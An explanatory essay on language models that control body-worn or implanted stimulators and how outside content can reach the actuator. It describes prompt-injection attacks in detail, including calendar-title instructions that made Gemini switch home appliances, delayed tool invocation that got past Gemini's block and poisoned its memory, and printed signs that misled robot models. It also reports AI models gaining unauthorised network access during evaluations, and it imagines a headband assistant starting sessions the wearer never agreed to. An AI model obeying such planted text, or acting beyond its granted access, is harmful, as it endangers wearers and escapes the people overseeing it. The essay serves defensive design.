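# Language Models That Control Devices on or in the Body: Keeping Outside Content Away from the Actuator

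## How a language model comes to control a device

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it only produces text. Developers can connect that text to other software that searches the web, sends an email or starts a motor. Researchers have begun to connect LLMs to muscle stimulators worn on the body, and in principle could do the same with scalp stimulators, implants and drug pumps. Each of these devices has an actuator, the part that acts on the world or the body, such as an electrode, a motor, a valve or a heater.

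A useful assistant reads messages, web pages and calendar entries, many of them from people the wearer has never met. The same model also controls the actuator, so someone who can write text that the model reads may be able to affect what the device does.

### From a sentence to a current

The worked examples use an invented headband. Its two electrodes rest on the scalp and pass a current of at most 2 mA (thousandths of an ampere) between them in 20-minute programs. The headband's assistant, built on a language model, reads web pages and the wearer's messages and calendar. The only command it can send the device is `set_current(milliamps, minutes)`.

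Suppose the wearer asks for a gentle session before her next meeting. The app assembles the model's context, which is everything the model receives as input: the maker's standing instructions, a description of `set_current` and its two numbers, the wearer's request, and the calendar entries the app has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and continues it. Its training has made a short structured record the likely continuation, so it outputs one with the command's name and the values 1.0 and 20. Engineers call such a record a tool call.

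At this point the tool call is still text and has had no effect on the wearer. An ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, finds the call, extracts the function name and the numbers, and runs that function. The function sends a message to the headband, whose built-in software sets the current. The harness then appends the result to the context and the model continues, perhaps with a sentence telling the wearer that the session has started.

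The control interface is the set of commands that software uses to start, stop or adjust an actuator. Write access is permission to send commands that change something, as opposed to reading the device's state. Robots controlled by language models work in the same way. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain into four parts. In the planning module, the model breaks a request such as "clean the kitchen" into steps. A translation module turns the steps into function calls, scripts or motor commands, which the hardware executes. A feedback loop then returns the observed outcome to the model.

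Until recently each maker built its own software to connect a model to a device. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a trial of a shared specification, described in its *Model Hardware Standard research preview*. A standard driver, the software between a computer and a piece of hardware, offers simple "read" and "write" commands ("get temperature", "set temperature"). It also generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. Users can supply the information for that file in plain language. An agent can also combine driver commands into a script. In one test Anthropic's model Claude nudged a laser, watched the beam through a camera, and then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command and no further reasoning by the model. Such scripts save time, but they also allow one decision by the model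 to set off many physical actions before the model processes any new observation.

A model takes seconds to answer, but a motor or a current source needs correcting many times in that interval. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) therefore treats the model as a slow supervisor above a fast conventional controller. At irregular times *t*ₖ the model returns a set of parameters θ(*t*ₖ), such as a target or a limit, and the controller holds those values until the next successful call, even if other calls fail or time out in between. This is a drawback for the headband, because once the device has accepted `set_current(2, 20)`, the current runs for 20 minutes even if the connection to the model is lost.

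### Devices that read the body and devices that act on it

The term brain-computer interface (BCI) covers devices that record brain activity to produce commands, stimulate the brain, or do both. The label is almost useless for judging safety, which depends on whether the model has write access to something that touches the body.

NeuroChat, a language-model tutor, has no actuator. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (2025) describes how it estimates a learner's engagement from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and adjusts the difficulty, style and pace of the lesson. The worst result of any command it can issue is a bad lesson. Systems that pass decoded brain signals to a software agent also only read the body, but the agent may be able to control a wheelchair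 or a bank account.

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) devices pass current through the skin to make a muscle contract, so they can move a limb that the wearer meant to keep still. Scalp stimulators send current or magnetic pulses towards the brain. Implanted stimulators send current from electrodes inside the body, where the patient cannot pull them off. A drug pump differs from these devices because switching it off does not remove the dose already delivered.

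Robots and home appliances are similar to devices on or in the body, except that a person can usually step away from a robot arm or an oven. With all of them, the effect of a command depends on the situation. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" may be harmless in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Similarly, a command that flexes the forearm has little effect on someone sitting at a desk but could scald someone holding a pan of boiling water. The tool call is identical, so a filter that checks only the words of the command cannot distinguish the two situations.

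### What exists in 2026

Computers controlled muscle and brain stimulation before language models were involved. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026) treats computer control of the body as a research field, with a literature on muscle stimulation and on electrical currents that disturb the sense of balance. In *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to adjust magnetic brain stimulation in response to recorded brain activity. Language models bring outside content, such as a stranger's email, into a loop that would not otherwise receive it. The examples of language models controlling devices on the body are research prototypes, including Human Operator and a muscle-stimulation system from the University of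 Chicago.

The most advanced uses off the body are in laboratories. Anthropic reports that its partners have connected equipment including microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms, and that at the quantum-computing company QuEra an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser's frequency lock without human help 99.3% of the time. Consumer robots are at an earlier stage. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Sathishkumar Balasubramanian of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, said that most of what he saw was prototypes and none of it was in mass use. But Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) notes that Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models, launched a robotic duck on the day Anthropic announced its standard.

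The closest clinical example is UpDoc, an app that guides adults with diabetes through changes to their insulin dose. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it on 23 December 2025, and in June 2026 the company presented it as the first cleared platform of its kind to use patient-facing language models. According to the FDA's summary, clinicians set the dosing instructions, and the conversation service is separate from the clinical service. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's commentary, adds that a fixed algorithm handles the dosing while the language model handles the conversation.

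Sources disagree on whether it counts as a medical use of generative AI. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Both statements could be true if the regulated part is the dosing, which contains no generative model, but that is a guess. The rules are also unsettled, and in August the FDA asked for public comment on how to assess such devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper ties risk to how strongly the software directs or takes an action and how severe a wrong output would be. An assistant that calls `set_current` by itself would be at the autonomous end of that scale.

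None of the works named so far reports an injury caused by a language model's command to a device. The closest case is a 2022 accident, described in Semiconductor Engineering, in which a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger when the child did not move his hand away in time. The account does not mention a language model. The lack of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety, because these works are surveys, product notices and commentary rather than injury registers, and very few people have yet worn a device of this sort.

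### One channel for data and commands

A sentence in a calendar entry can start a current because a language model receives commands and outside content through the same channel. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares this weakness to one in the telephone network of the 1960s. Anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, and a hacker named John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not remove the weakness while commands to the switch travelled down the same line as callers' voices. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the switch with tones.

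Schneier compares a language model to the telephone network before its redesign, when voice and control signals shared a channel. He argues that, unlike with the telephone network, nobody knows how to split the model's channel, because the model is useful only if its input can change what it does. He says that models "self-modify" on their input, which is imprecise. In ordinary use the model's weights stay fixed, and the input changes only what the model computes next. His argument still holds, because a fixed model whose output depends on every token in its context is just as exposed.

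Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. Programmers are likely to compare it to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They can prevent SQL injection by passing the text to the database as a labelled parameter, which the database engine never interprets as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same remedy for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between the two. Developers can lower the success rate of attacks by marking some of the text as data or training the model to give it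 less weight, but these measures do not give the model the separation that a database engine has.

David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The headband's assistant fits this description well because it is allowed to set the current and it reads calendar invitations from people who are not. David C also suggests judging the danger by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the headband, that means asking what a stranger could do by calling `set_current` directly.

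Schneier allows that someone may one day separate the data and control paths inside a model, while David C thinks it possible that nobody ever fully will. A designer doesn't need to settle this question. Telephone engineers dealt with callers' whistles by changing the equipment around the callers, and designers can likewise change the equipment around a model. Schneier's advice to use a narrower system where one will do also applies here, since a button that starts a 20-minute program, for example, needs no language model.

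### Three causes of a wrong command

The first cause is hostile material in untrusted content, meaning any input that someone other than the wearer or the maker could have written or altered. For the headband, that covers nearly everything the assistant reads, including messages from other people, web pages, and the calendar, because others can send invitations to it. If the wearer asks for a summary of a page that contains text aimed at the assistant, that text can lead the assistant to make a tool call along with the summary.

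Language models can make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at the test-equipment maker Keysight, told Semiconductor Engineering that he often sees the same prompt produce different outputs. Huang and colleagues cite work in which a robot behaved differently when told to "pick up" a red ball and when told to "grab" it. In Anthropic's trial, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to see that errors were coming from foam in the samples, not a software bug. With the headband, a simple mistake may be the worst. If the model swaps the two numbers, a request for 2 mA over 20 minutes becomes `set_current(20, 2)`, a well-formed tool call for ten times the permitted current.

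Du and Chan give this kind of error a mathematical form. They write the model's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the value an ideal supervisor would have chosen and δ is the error, and they assume that large errors are rare:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

Here β(ε) is an upper bound on the probability that the error exceeds ε. If the controller responds smoothly to its parameters, the disturbance to the physical system is at most a constant times ‖δ‖, so a system that tolerates bounded disturbances will stay within bounds. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because the assumptions have to be justified for each device.

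The assumption about rare errors looks weakest when content is hostile. A maker can estimate β by running the assistant on thousands of ordinary requests and counting the mistakes, but an attacker searches for an input that produces the large error and then sends it every time. A failure rate of one in a million under normal use is therefore very weak evidence of the rate under attack.

The remaining cause is a model that exceeds its authority even without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted inside both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks during an evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and it judged its incidents closer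 to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

The equivalent on the headband would be harder to notice. The wearer asks the assistant to help her stay alert through an afternoon of meetings and agrees to one session. When it ends, the assistant starts a second, then a third. These go beyond what she agreed to, even though nobody planted anything in her calendar and every number is within range.

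These causes need different fixes. Screening incoming text for attacks does not prevent swapped numbers, and a more accurate model may still run a third session. But the headband receives the same two numbers whatever the cause, so a check at the control interface can refuse 20 mA in every case. The numbers alone don't reveal whether `set_current(2, 20)` came from the wearer's wish or from a stranger's web page.

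## Tracing every route from outside content to the actuator

No one can tell from the numbers in a call who prompted it, so the designer needs to know every way a stranger's text could lead to a `set_current` call. Finding them is mostly clerical work and doesn't require guessing what an attacker would write.

### The trace, in order

1. List every input to the model. The place to look is the context that the harness assembles. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots controlled by language models, names typed text, text recognised in images, transcribed speech, web retrieval, the robot's memory and other agents. To these a designer should add the device's own status and error messages, the maker's standing instructions and the descriptions of the commands.

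2. Beside each input, write down who could have written or altered it. The owner of an account often did not write what is in it, as with the invitations in the wearer's calendar. Short fields such as titles count as well: Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, warn that a restaurant's name in a map listing could carry instructions to an assistant that suggests places to eat.

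3. Follow each input through memory, summaries and other tools. Text that enters in one place can end up in a saved note or in another tool's output, and the model may read it again weeks later. At each stop, copy across the list of possible writers. If the assistant summarises a stranger's email, the stranger stays on the list for the summary, even though the assistant chose every word. Engineers call a record of where data came from its provenance.

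4. Stop at each command that changes the device. Commands that pause it or switch it off belong here too, since *AuthGuard-R* cites attacks that keep a robot idle with false but plausible warnings. So do ways of sending the command without the model, such as a button in the app or a second program on the same computer.

A route stays on the list even if the model usually ignores text that arrives that way, because the list covers every way outside content could reach the actuator. A later section explains why the model's judgement cannot serve as the barrier.

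Designers tend to check outside content most closely and trust the user's request. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) treats the request as a separate route, because an attacker may alter the instruction before it reaches the agent, for example in a queue of waiting tasks or in a call from another program. The headband's wearer may also paste in a paragraph that someone else wrote, which the app will then label as her request.

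### Text in front of a camera

If a device has a camera, anyone who can put up a sign in its view can add text to its model's input. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with a robotic vehicle whose decisions came from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They placed a second vehicle in its path, so that the right decision was to stop, and gave the model camera views taken in varied lighting and positions. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to drive on in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the second vehicle, and 92.5% with the sign off to the side. InternVL, an open-source model, did so in 17% of cases without a sign, 54% with the sign on the vehicle, and 42% with it off to the side.

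Burbano and colleagues had tuned the wording and look of the signs using earlier photographs of similar scenes, and did not need access to the vehicle's software. In one example, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

Untuned notes also work, though less often. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was meant to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. They showed three models still photographs of the scene and asked what the arm should do, so no arm moved. They ran 5,670 trials, some with a harmless greeting instead of an attack. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B.

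Generic labels and the greeting never worked, but notes that posed as messages from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers phrased the task. The model's stated reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, so these models had processed the text and followed it. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention to text in the scene and suspect that a more conspicuous note would succeed more often.

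These are older models, and their success rates are weak evidence about the ones a maker would buy today. *When Prompts Control Robots* calls its own rates an upper bound, because its experiments added the text directly to the agent's observations, so the camera could not misread it. The exact rate hardly matters for the trace, though, because a sign that works one time in twenty can stay on a wall all day and be read many times.

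Wearers take the device's camera into places that nobody has checked. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) studies the same weakness in smart glasses and other assistive devices, where text in the surroundings can change what the model tells the user. A wearer with poor sight may be unable to see the text that caused the change.

### Calendar invitations that operated a boiler

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated a complete route through a commercial product, from a stranger's text to a physical effect. They attacked three assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts.

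The assistants had one central model, the orchestrator, which planned the work and handed tasks to agents for particular services, such as Google Calendar or Google Home. Google had foreseen some of the danger, so only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent kept its context private. But agents had to return their results to the orchestrator, and the calendar agent's results included event titles.

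The attack on home appliances used the mobile app. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. Users can let events appear at once from any sender, at once only from known senders, or only after they respond to the invitation. Nassi and colleagues expect most people never to change the default. They also point out that an ex-partner or a colleague may already count as a known sender.

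Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent then fetches the entries and passes their titles, including the planted instructions, into the orchestrator's context. The instructions set a condition that the victim later meets by typing something ordinary, such as a word of thanks. The orchestrator then calls the Google Home agent, which turns on the boiler, opens the windows or switches the lights.

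The calendar and the boiler are connected through the orchestrator's context, although an architecture diagram would show no line between them. The trace therefore has to follow the output of every tool to whatever reads it next. Other attacks in the study used the same path to delete calendar events, start a Zoom call that showed the victim on video, and send the subject of an email to a server that the attacker controlled.

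All of these attacks worked only after the victim asked a question. Nassi and colleagues expect variants that need no action from the victim, aimed at software that runs a model whenever a message arrives, for instance to summarise notifications. A headband assistant that summarised new messages automatically would let outside content reach the model while the wearer slept.

### Instructions that wait and instructions that stay

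The delay in the boiler attack defeats the reasonable safeguard of blocking sensitive tools while the model is processing untrusted data. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had earlier described the simpler version of the attack in *Google Gemini*. A user asks the model to analyse an email, and the model follows instructions in the email and calls a tool. The safeguard is one remedy for this, and Gemini generally applied it to certain tools by the time of Rehberger's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

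Rehberger got past the block by tying the planted instruction to something the user was likely to say later. When the user says it, the model treats the action as something the user wants. In an Ars Technica excerpt in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, he compares the trick to phishing. A log of such an attack would show a user message immediately before the command, so a designer who checks only the latest message will miss the route from the outside content.

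Rehberger used the same delay to change Gemini's long-term memory, which stores facts about the user across sessions, so a false entry outlasts the conversation in which the model read the document. According to Techzine, he had previously planted a false entry in ChatGPT's memory saying that its user was 102 years old. That entry was harmless, but a false note about how much current a wearer is used to would affect every later session that relied on it.

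Techzine also reports that Google responded to earlier attacks that leaked data through links by limiting the links Gemini could display. This blocked the known route for leaking data, but Google took no further steps against delayed instructions. Blocking the route would not help the maker of a stimulator, because the route is the electrode and the product cannot work without it.

### How the study rated the risk

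Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They first identify what the user could lose and who might attack, then score each threat for impact and likelihood and combine the two scores in a table. A threat's impact is the worst of its four ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack.

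For the calendar attack, the study's description gives 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise (a computing graduate), 3 for opportunity (any time), 2 for knowledge (the victim's email address), 3 for preparation (under a day) and 2 for user interaction (a question people ask often):

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely", the top band. The ratings for the three appliance attacks were:

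| Effect | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy | Risk as found | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights switched | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |
| Boiler turned on | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |
| Windows opened | Negligible | Minor | Severe | Critical | Critical | Medium |

The study rated the operational effect of each appliance attack as minor because the victim could easily reverse it by closing the window or turning off the boiler. The overall score was higher because an open window could let in a burglar or a photographer.

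Reversibility is a poor guide for a device on the body, because stopping a current does not undo the stimulation already delivered through the scalp. A maker who borrows this method should use the worst-case analysis in the next section to replace the operational scale.

The main result is that 73% of the threats carried a high to critical risk, but the study's list puts 10 of 14 in that range, which is 71%. The difference may arise because the summary table lists the video-streaming attack twice, once by calendar and once by email, and counting both would give 11 of 15, or 73%. The study doesn't explain the difference. One of the 14 threats, disinformation, relies on Rehberger's earlier demonstration rather than a new experiment.

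The estimates in the last column deserve more caution. They assume defences that include isolating agents from each other, stopping one agent's output from triggering another, and asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data. Nassi and colleagues judged that an attacker would then need an AI expert, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge and months of work. Those assumptions give scores of 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 1.17, which is just below the 1.2 limit of the "unlikely" band. If a computing graduate could still manage the attack, one score would rise by a point and the average would rise to 1.33. The likelihood would then become "moderately likely", and the risk of opening the windows would go from medium back to high.

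### Google's response and a later attack

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes. Google said in a statement that it had introduced more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions, and that it had tested these internally. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. Google's changes only partly match the defences that the study assumed, so the study's risk estimates do not describe Gemini after the fixes.

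In January 2026 the security company Miggo described another attack on Gemini, which placed instructions in the description field of a calendar invitation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the attack could expose private meeting data. Android Authority reports that it worked despite the changes Google had made after the 2025 study, and that Google has since added further protections. Miggo's attack did not operate any device, so it doesn't show that attackers could control the boiler again. But it relied on carefully worded ordinary language, which is evidence against the assumption that getting past the new defences would take months and a cluster of processors.

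### Human Operator, from camera to forearm

The route in the Human Operator prototype is short and ends in a muscle. Min's *What if AI could move your hand?* describes demonstrations in which the system makes a wearer's hand wave, play piano notes and form an "OK" sign. Six people built the prototype in 48 hours at HARD MODE, an MIT Media Lab hackathon held in March 2026, where it won the Learn track. University of Waterloo's *Engineering student takes top prize at MIT's hardware-AI hackathon* (2026) reports that about 200 people took part in the event.

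A team member's account, *Human Operator*, describes one system's path from camera to electrodes. The wearer's camera captures the scene from her point of view, and she speaks a request. The application sends the images and the request to Anthropic's Claude through its API, the interface that other programs use to call the model. Claude returns a sequence of motor commands, such as one to press the index finger. A Flask server, a small web server on the local computer, forwards the commands over a serial connection to an Arduino microcontroller. The Arduino switches relays that direct pulses from a stimulation unit to gel electrodes on the forearm.

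Other people could write to two inputs in this chain, the microphone and the camera. The microphone may pick up anyone within earshot, including a voice from a loudspeaker. MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* describes the speech input as open-ended, so a speaker is not limited to a menu of gestures. The camera picks up any text in front of the wearer, and text seen this way misled the models in the robot experiments. Human Operator's published design does not include email or web browsing, so it has fewer routes than the headband.

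Two other routes bypass the model. SourcePulse's *Human-Operator*, a third-party summary of the project's public code repository, mentions one, a manual control program for calibrating the hardware and testing stimulation directly. The other is the Flask server, which accepts commands from another program. The designer of a similar product would need to know which programs can reach it.

According to SourcePulse, the team's software starts in a relay-only mode, and full stimulation stays off unless someone deliberately enables it. The project's notes call for supervision, informed consent and conservative intensity settings, and they exclude people for whom muscle stimulation is medically unsuitable. These are sensible precautions against an accidental shock, but how much the relay-only default protects the wearer depends on the wiring. In the team member's account, the relays themselves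 direct the pulses, so switching a relay might still deliver current if someone has connected a stimulation unit and turned it on by hand.

None of these precautions checks where a command came from. The team member's account describes no check between Claude's commands and the relays, such as a list of permitted movements or a maximum pulse length. The project's site, Human Operator's *We gave AI a body*, describes five steps from voice to muscle but mentions no safeguard. According to SourcePulse, the design separates planning from hardware control. The server between them would be a natural place for a command gate, an ordinary program that passes or refuses each command, but SourcePulse's summary does not say whether the server acts as one. The code or the Arduino's firmware may contain limits that these descriptions leave out, so a reviewer should enter "unknown" until someone has checked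 the code line by line.

None of these accounts reports an attack on Human Operator. A weekend prototype is an unlikely target, and its makers present it as a way to provoke discussion, not as a product. The design still matters because a small team with an API key and hobby electronics could build the whole chain in two days.

### The headband's route table

The headband has no camera, but its assistant reads far more of other people's writing than Human Operator does. For the table, suppose that the assistant accepts speech as well as typing, saves notes about the wearer's preferences, and shortens long conversations by summarising them. Suppose also that calling `set_current` with 0 mA ends a session. Every route then ends at `set_current`, whether it starts a current or ends a session early.

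| Input | Who could have written it | How it reaches `set_current` |
|---|---|---|
| Typed or spoken request | The wearer; anyone within earshot; the author of any text she pastes in | It enters the context directly |
| Calendar entries | Anyone whose invitation the calendar accepts | The app fetches them when she asks about her day; instructions in them can wait for a later message |
| Messages | Anyone who has her number or address | The assistant reads or summarises them, and the text stays in the context |
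| Web pages | The site's owner, advertisers and people who post comments | The browsing tool returns the page to the model |
| Saved notes | Everyone who could have written the text behind the note | The app loads them into every later session |
| Conversation summary | Everyone whose text appeared in the conversation | It replaces the older part of the context |
| Status and error messages | The maker; anyone who can interfere with the wireless link | The harness adds them after each call |
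| Standing instructions and command description | The maker; anyone who can tamper with an update | They are part of every context |
| Buttons in the app; the wireless link itself | Anyone holding the unlocked phone; any device that can pair with the headband | The command reaches the headband without passing through the model |

The saved notes and the conversation summary are the easiest rows to get wrong. Each inherits its writers from other rows, so a single invitation from a stranger is enough to add that stranger to the list. A designer may miss this and write "maker" in the second column because both look like the assistant's own work.

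Suppose a stranger sends the wearer a calendar invitation in March with a planted claim that she always uses the full 2 mA. When she asks the assistant what her week looks like, it reads the invitation and saves the claim as a preference. In May she asks for her usual session, and the model outputs `set_current(2, 20)`. The request is genuine, and both numbers are within the headband's limits. Deleting the invitation in April would have made no difference, because the preference was already in memory. The figure could be traced to the stranger only if the saved preference recorded its source.

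Any new feature can add a row to the table. If the maker later lets the wearer show the assistant a photograph, the table will need a row for text in images, and anyone who can print text will be among its possible authors.

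## Working out the worst the device can do

The route table shows who could make the headband act, but not how badly the wearer could be hurt. To find that out, the designer assumes that the model will send the most harmful command its access permits, at the worst moment and as often as the device will accept it. How likely this is doesn't matter yet. The worst-case harm depends on measurable things, such as current, electrode area and battery charge, and the estimate stays valid when the maker changes the model.

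Assume for now that the headband's own electronics refuse anything above 2 mA or 20 minutes. Then the worst single command is `set_current(2, 20)`. The worst sequence of commands is easier to overlook. The model could send that same command repeatedly, since nothing in the command prevents it.

### Hazard, severity and probability

Medical device makers do this kind of analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one that exposes a person, property or the environment to a hazard (Johner Institute, *hazard and hazardous situation*). The headband's hazard is electrical energy. A hazardous situation begins when current flows through a dried-out sponge against someone's scalp, and the harm is the burn.

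The standard also gives incorrect information as an example of a hazard. Johner Institute notes that this often causes confusion, because information injures nobody directly and is only one link in a chain of causes. A planted calendar entry is one such link. Recording the entry as a cause and the current as the hazard helps, because one limit on the current then covers every entry anyone could write.

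A glossary from the software vendor Scilife defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a device on the body, a practical way to rate severity is by the harm that remains after the device stops. Tingling soon passes and reddened skin fades within hours, but a burn may need treatment and damaged brain tissue may never recover. This scale can replace the operational ratings in the Gemini study.

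Engineers often estimate the probability of harm in two steps, first how often something goes wrong and then how often that leads to harm. For example, a fault in a muscle stimulator might jerk the wearer's hand once a year, at a random moment. If she holds a kitchen knife for 15 minutes a day, or 1/96 of the time, the jerk should happen while she is holding it about once in 96 years. That estimate assumes that the timing of the jerk is independent of when she holds the knife. An attacker can wait until she is holding the knife and then cause the jerk, much as the calendar attack was set to trigger when the victim typed an ordinary word.

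Official guidance allows for this. ISO/TR 24971 (ISO, 2020), the companion to the standard, has separate headings for random faults, systematic faults, security vulnerabilities and risks whose probability cannot be estimated. According to RegDesk, the FDA asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability and how severe the harm would be. Ease of exploitation is a better measure than frequency, but it can change as soon as someone publishes a working method. Severity is a firmer basis for deciding what the model may control because it changes only when the device or its use changes.

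### Too much charge through an implanted electrode

The most obvious harm from a stimulator is too much energy. For electrodes inside the body, engineers often estimate the limit with a relation that R. V. Shannon published in 1992:

log₁₀(D) + log₁₀(Q) = k

Q is the charge delivered in one phase of a pulse, in microcoulombs (µC), and equals the current multiplied by the length of the phase. D is the charge density, or Q divided by the electrode's area in square centimetres. The chosen value of k sets the boundary between safe and damaging stimulation. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* puts k between 1.5 and 2.0, and *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation* describes 1.5 to 1.8 as the most common choice. A paper on retinal implants, *Stimulus waveform design for decreasing charge and increasing stimulation selectivity*,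 treats values below 1.85 as safe. These values assume charge in microcoulombs, but the nerve-stimulation review prints the formula with nanocoulombs, which would add 6 to every calculated k.

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes in the brain and a pulse generator under the skin drives them. *Hypothalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Reduces Weight Gain in an Obesity-Animal Model* gives the contact area of a clinical DBS electrode as 0.06 cm². It also gives 30 µC/cm² per phase as a conservative upper limit, which some clinical use exceeds. Suppose a stimulator normally delivers 3 mA for 90 microseconds (µs) per phase:

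Q = 3 mA × 90 µs = 0.27 µC

D = 0.27 / 0.06 = 4.5 µC/cm²

k = log₁₀(4.5) + log₁₀(0.27) = 0.65 − 0.57 = 0.08

Now suppose its software accepts up to 25 mA and 450 µs. These invented ranges illustrate what happens when a model can change either setting or both.

| Current and phase length | Q (µC) | D (µC/cm²) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mA, 90 µs | 0.27 | 4.5 | 0.08 |
| 3 mA, 450 µs | 1.35 | 22.5 | 1.48 |
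| 25 mA, 90 µs | 2.25 | 37.5 | 1.93 |
| 25 mA, 450 µs | 11.25 | 187.5 | 3.32 |

Lengthening the phase alone keeps the density under 30 µC/cm². Raising the current alone takes it slightly over and puts k in the range where sources disagree. Doing both raises the density to more than six times the limit and k to far above 2.0. Separate limits on current and phase length are therefore not enough, because the charge depends on their product. *Benchtop and bedside validation of a low-cost programmable cortical stimulator* describes a research device that avoids this problem by calculating the charge density from the requested settings and locking if it exceeds 30 µC/cm², the limit used in the first DBS system approved in the United States.

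The Barostim paper points out that the relation comes from flat platinum discs on the surface of the brain, so it doesn't transfer directly to other materials or tissues. The paper's coated electrodes caused no stimulation damage in living tissue at charge densities of up to 255 µC/cm², although the relation would put the threshold for an uncoated 1 mm disc at about 90 µC/cm². *Investigating the Precise Localization of the Grasping Action in the Mid-Cingulate Cortex* cites a human study that found 52–57 µC/cm² safe, and notes that the effects of frequency and duration remain unexamined. *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* adds that the relation also leaves out electrode geometry and contact material. More generally, *NeurostimML* observes that safety assessments rest on a limited set of parameters from a few studies.

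The calculation also covers only one phase of one pulse, and a stimulator running at 130 pulses a second delivers over 11 million pulses a day. A k as low as 0.08 therefore doesn't show that a command is harmless, though a k of 3.32 is still a good reason to refuse one.

### Six permitted sessions on the headband

The Shannon relation doesn't suit the headband, which passes a steady current through skin. Applied to one 20-minute session with 25 cm² electrodes, it would give a k above 11, yet researchers have given sessions of this kind to many people without serious harm. The better measures for the headband are current, time and total charge. One session at full current delivers:

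2 mA × 1,200 s = 2.4 coulombs (C)

Six headband sessions in succession deliver 14.4 C over two hours. Each command is within the headband's limits, but the total is outside the conditions that the main safety review covered. That review, by Bikson and colleagues in 2016, found no serious adverse effect in 33,200 sessions with 1,000 people. According to *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation in Post-stroke Chronic Aphasia*, the review defined conventional stimulation as at most 40 minutes, 4 mA and 7.2 C. Three headband sessions reach the charge limit and, at 60 minutes, exceed the time limit. Six deliver twice the maximum charge and take three times the maximum time.

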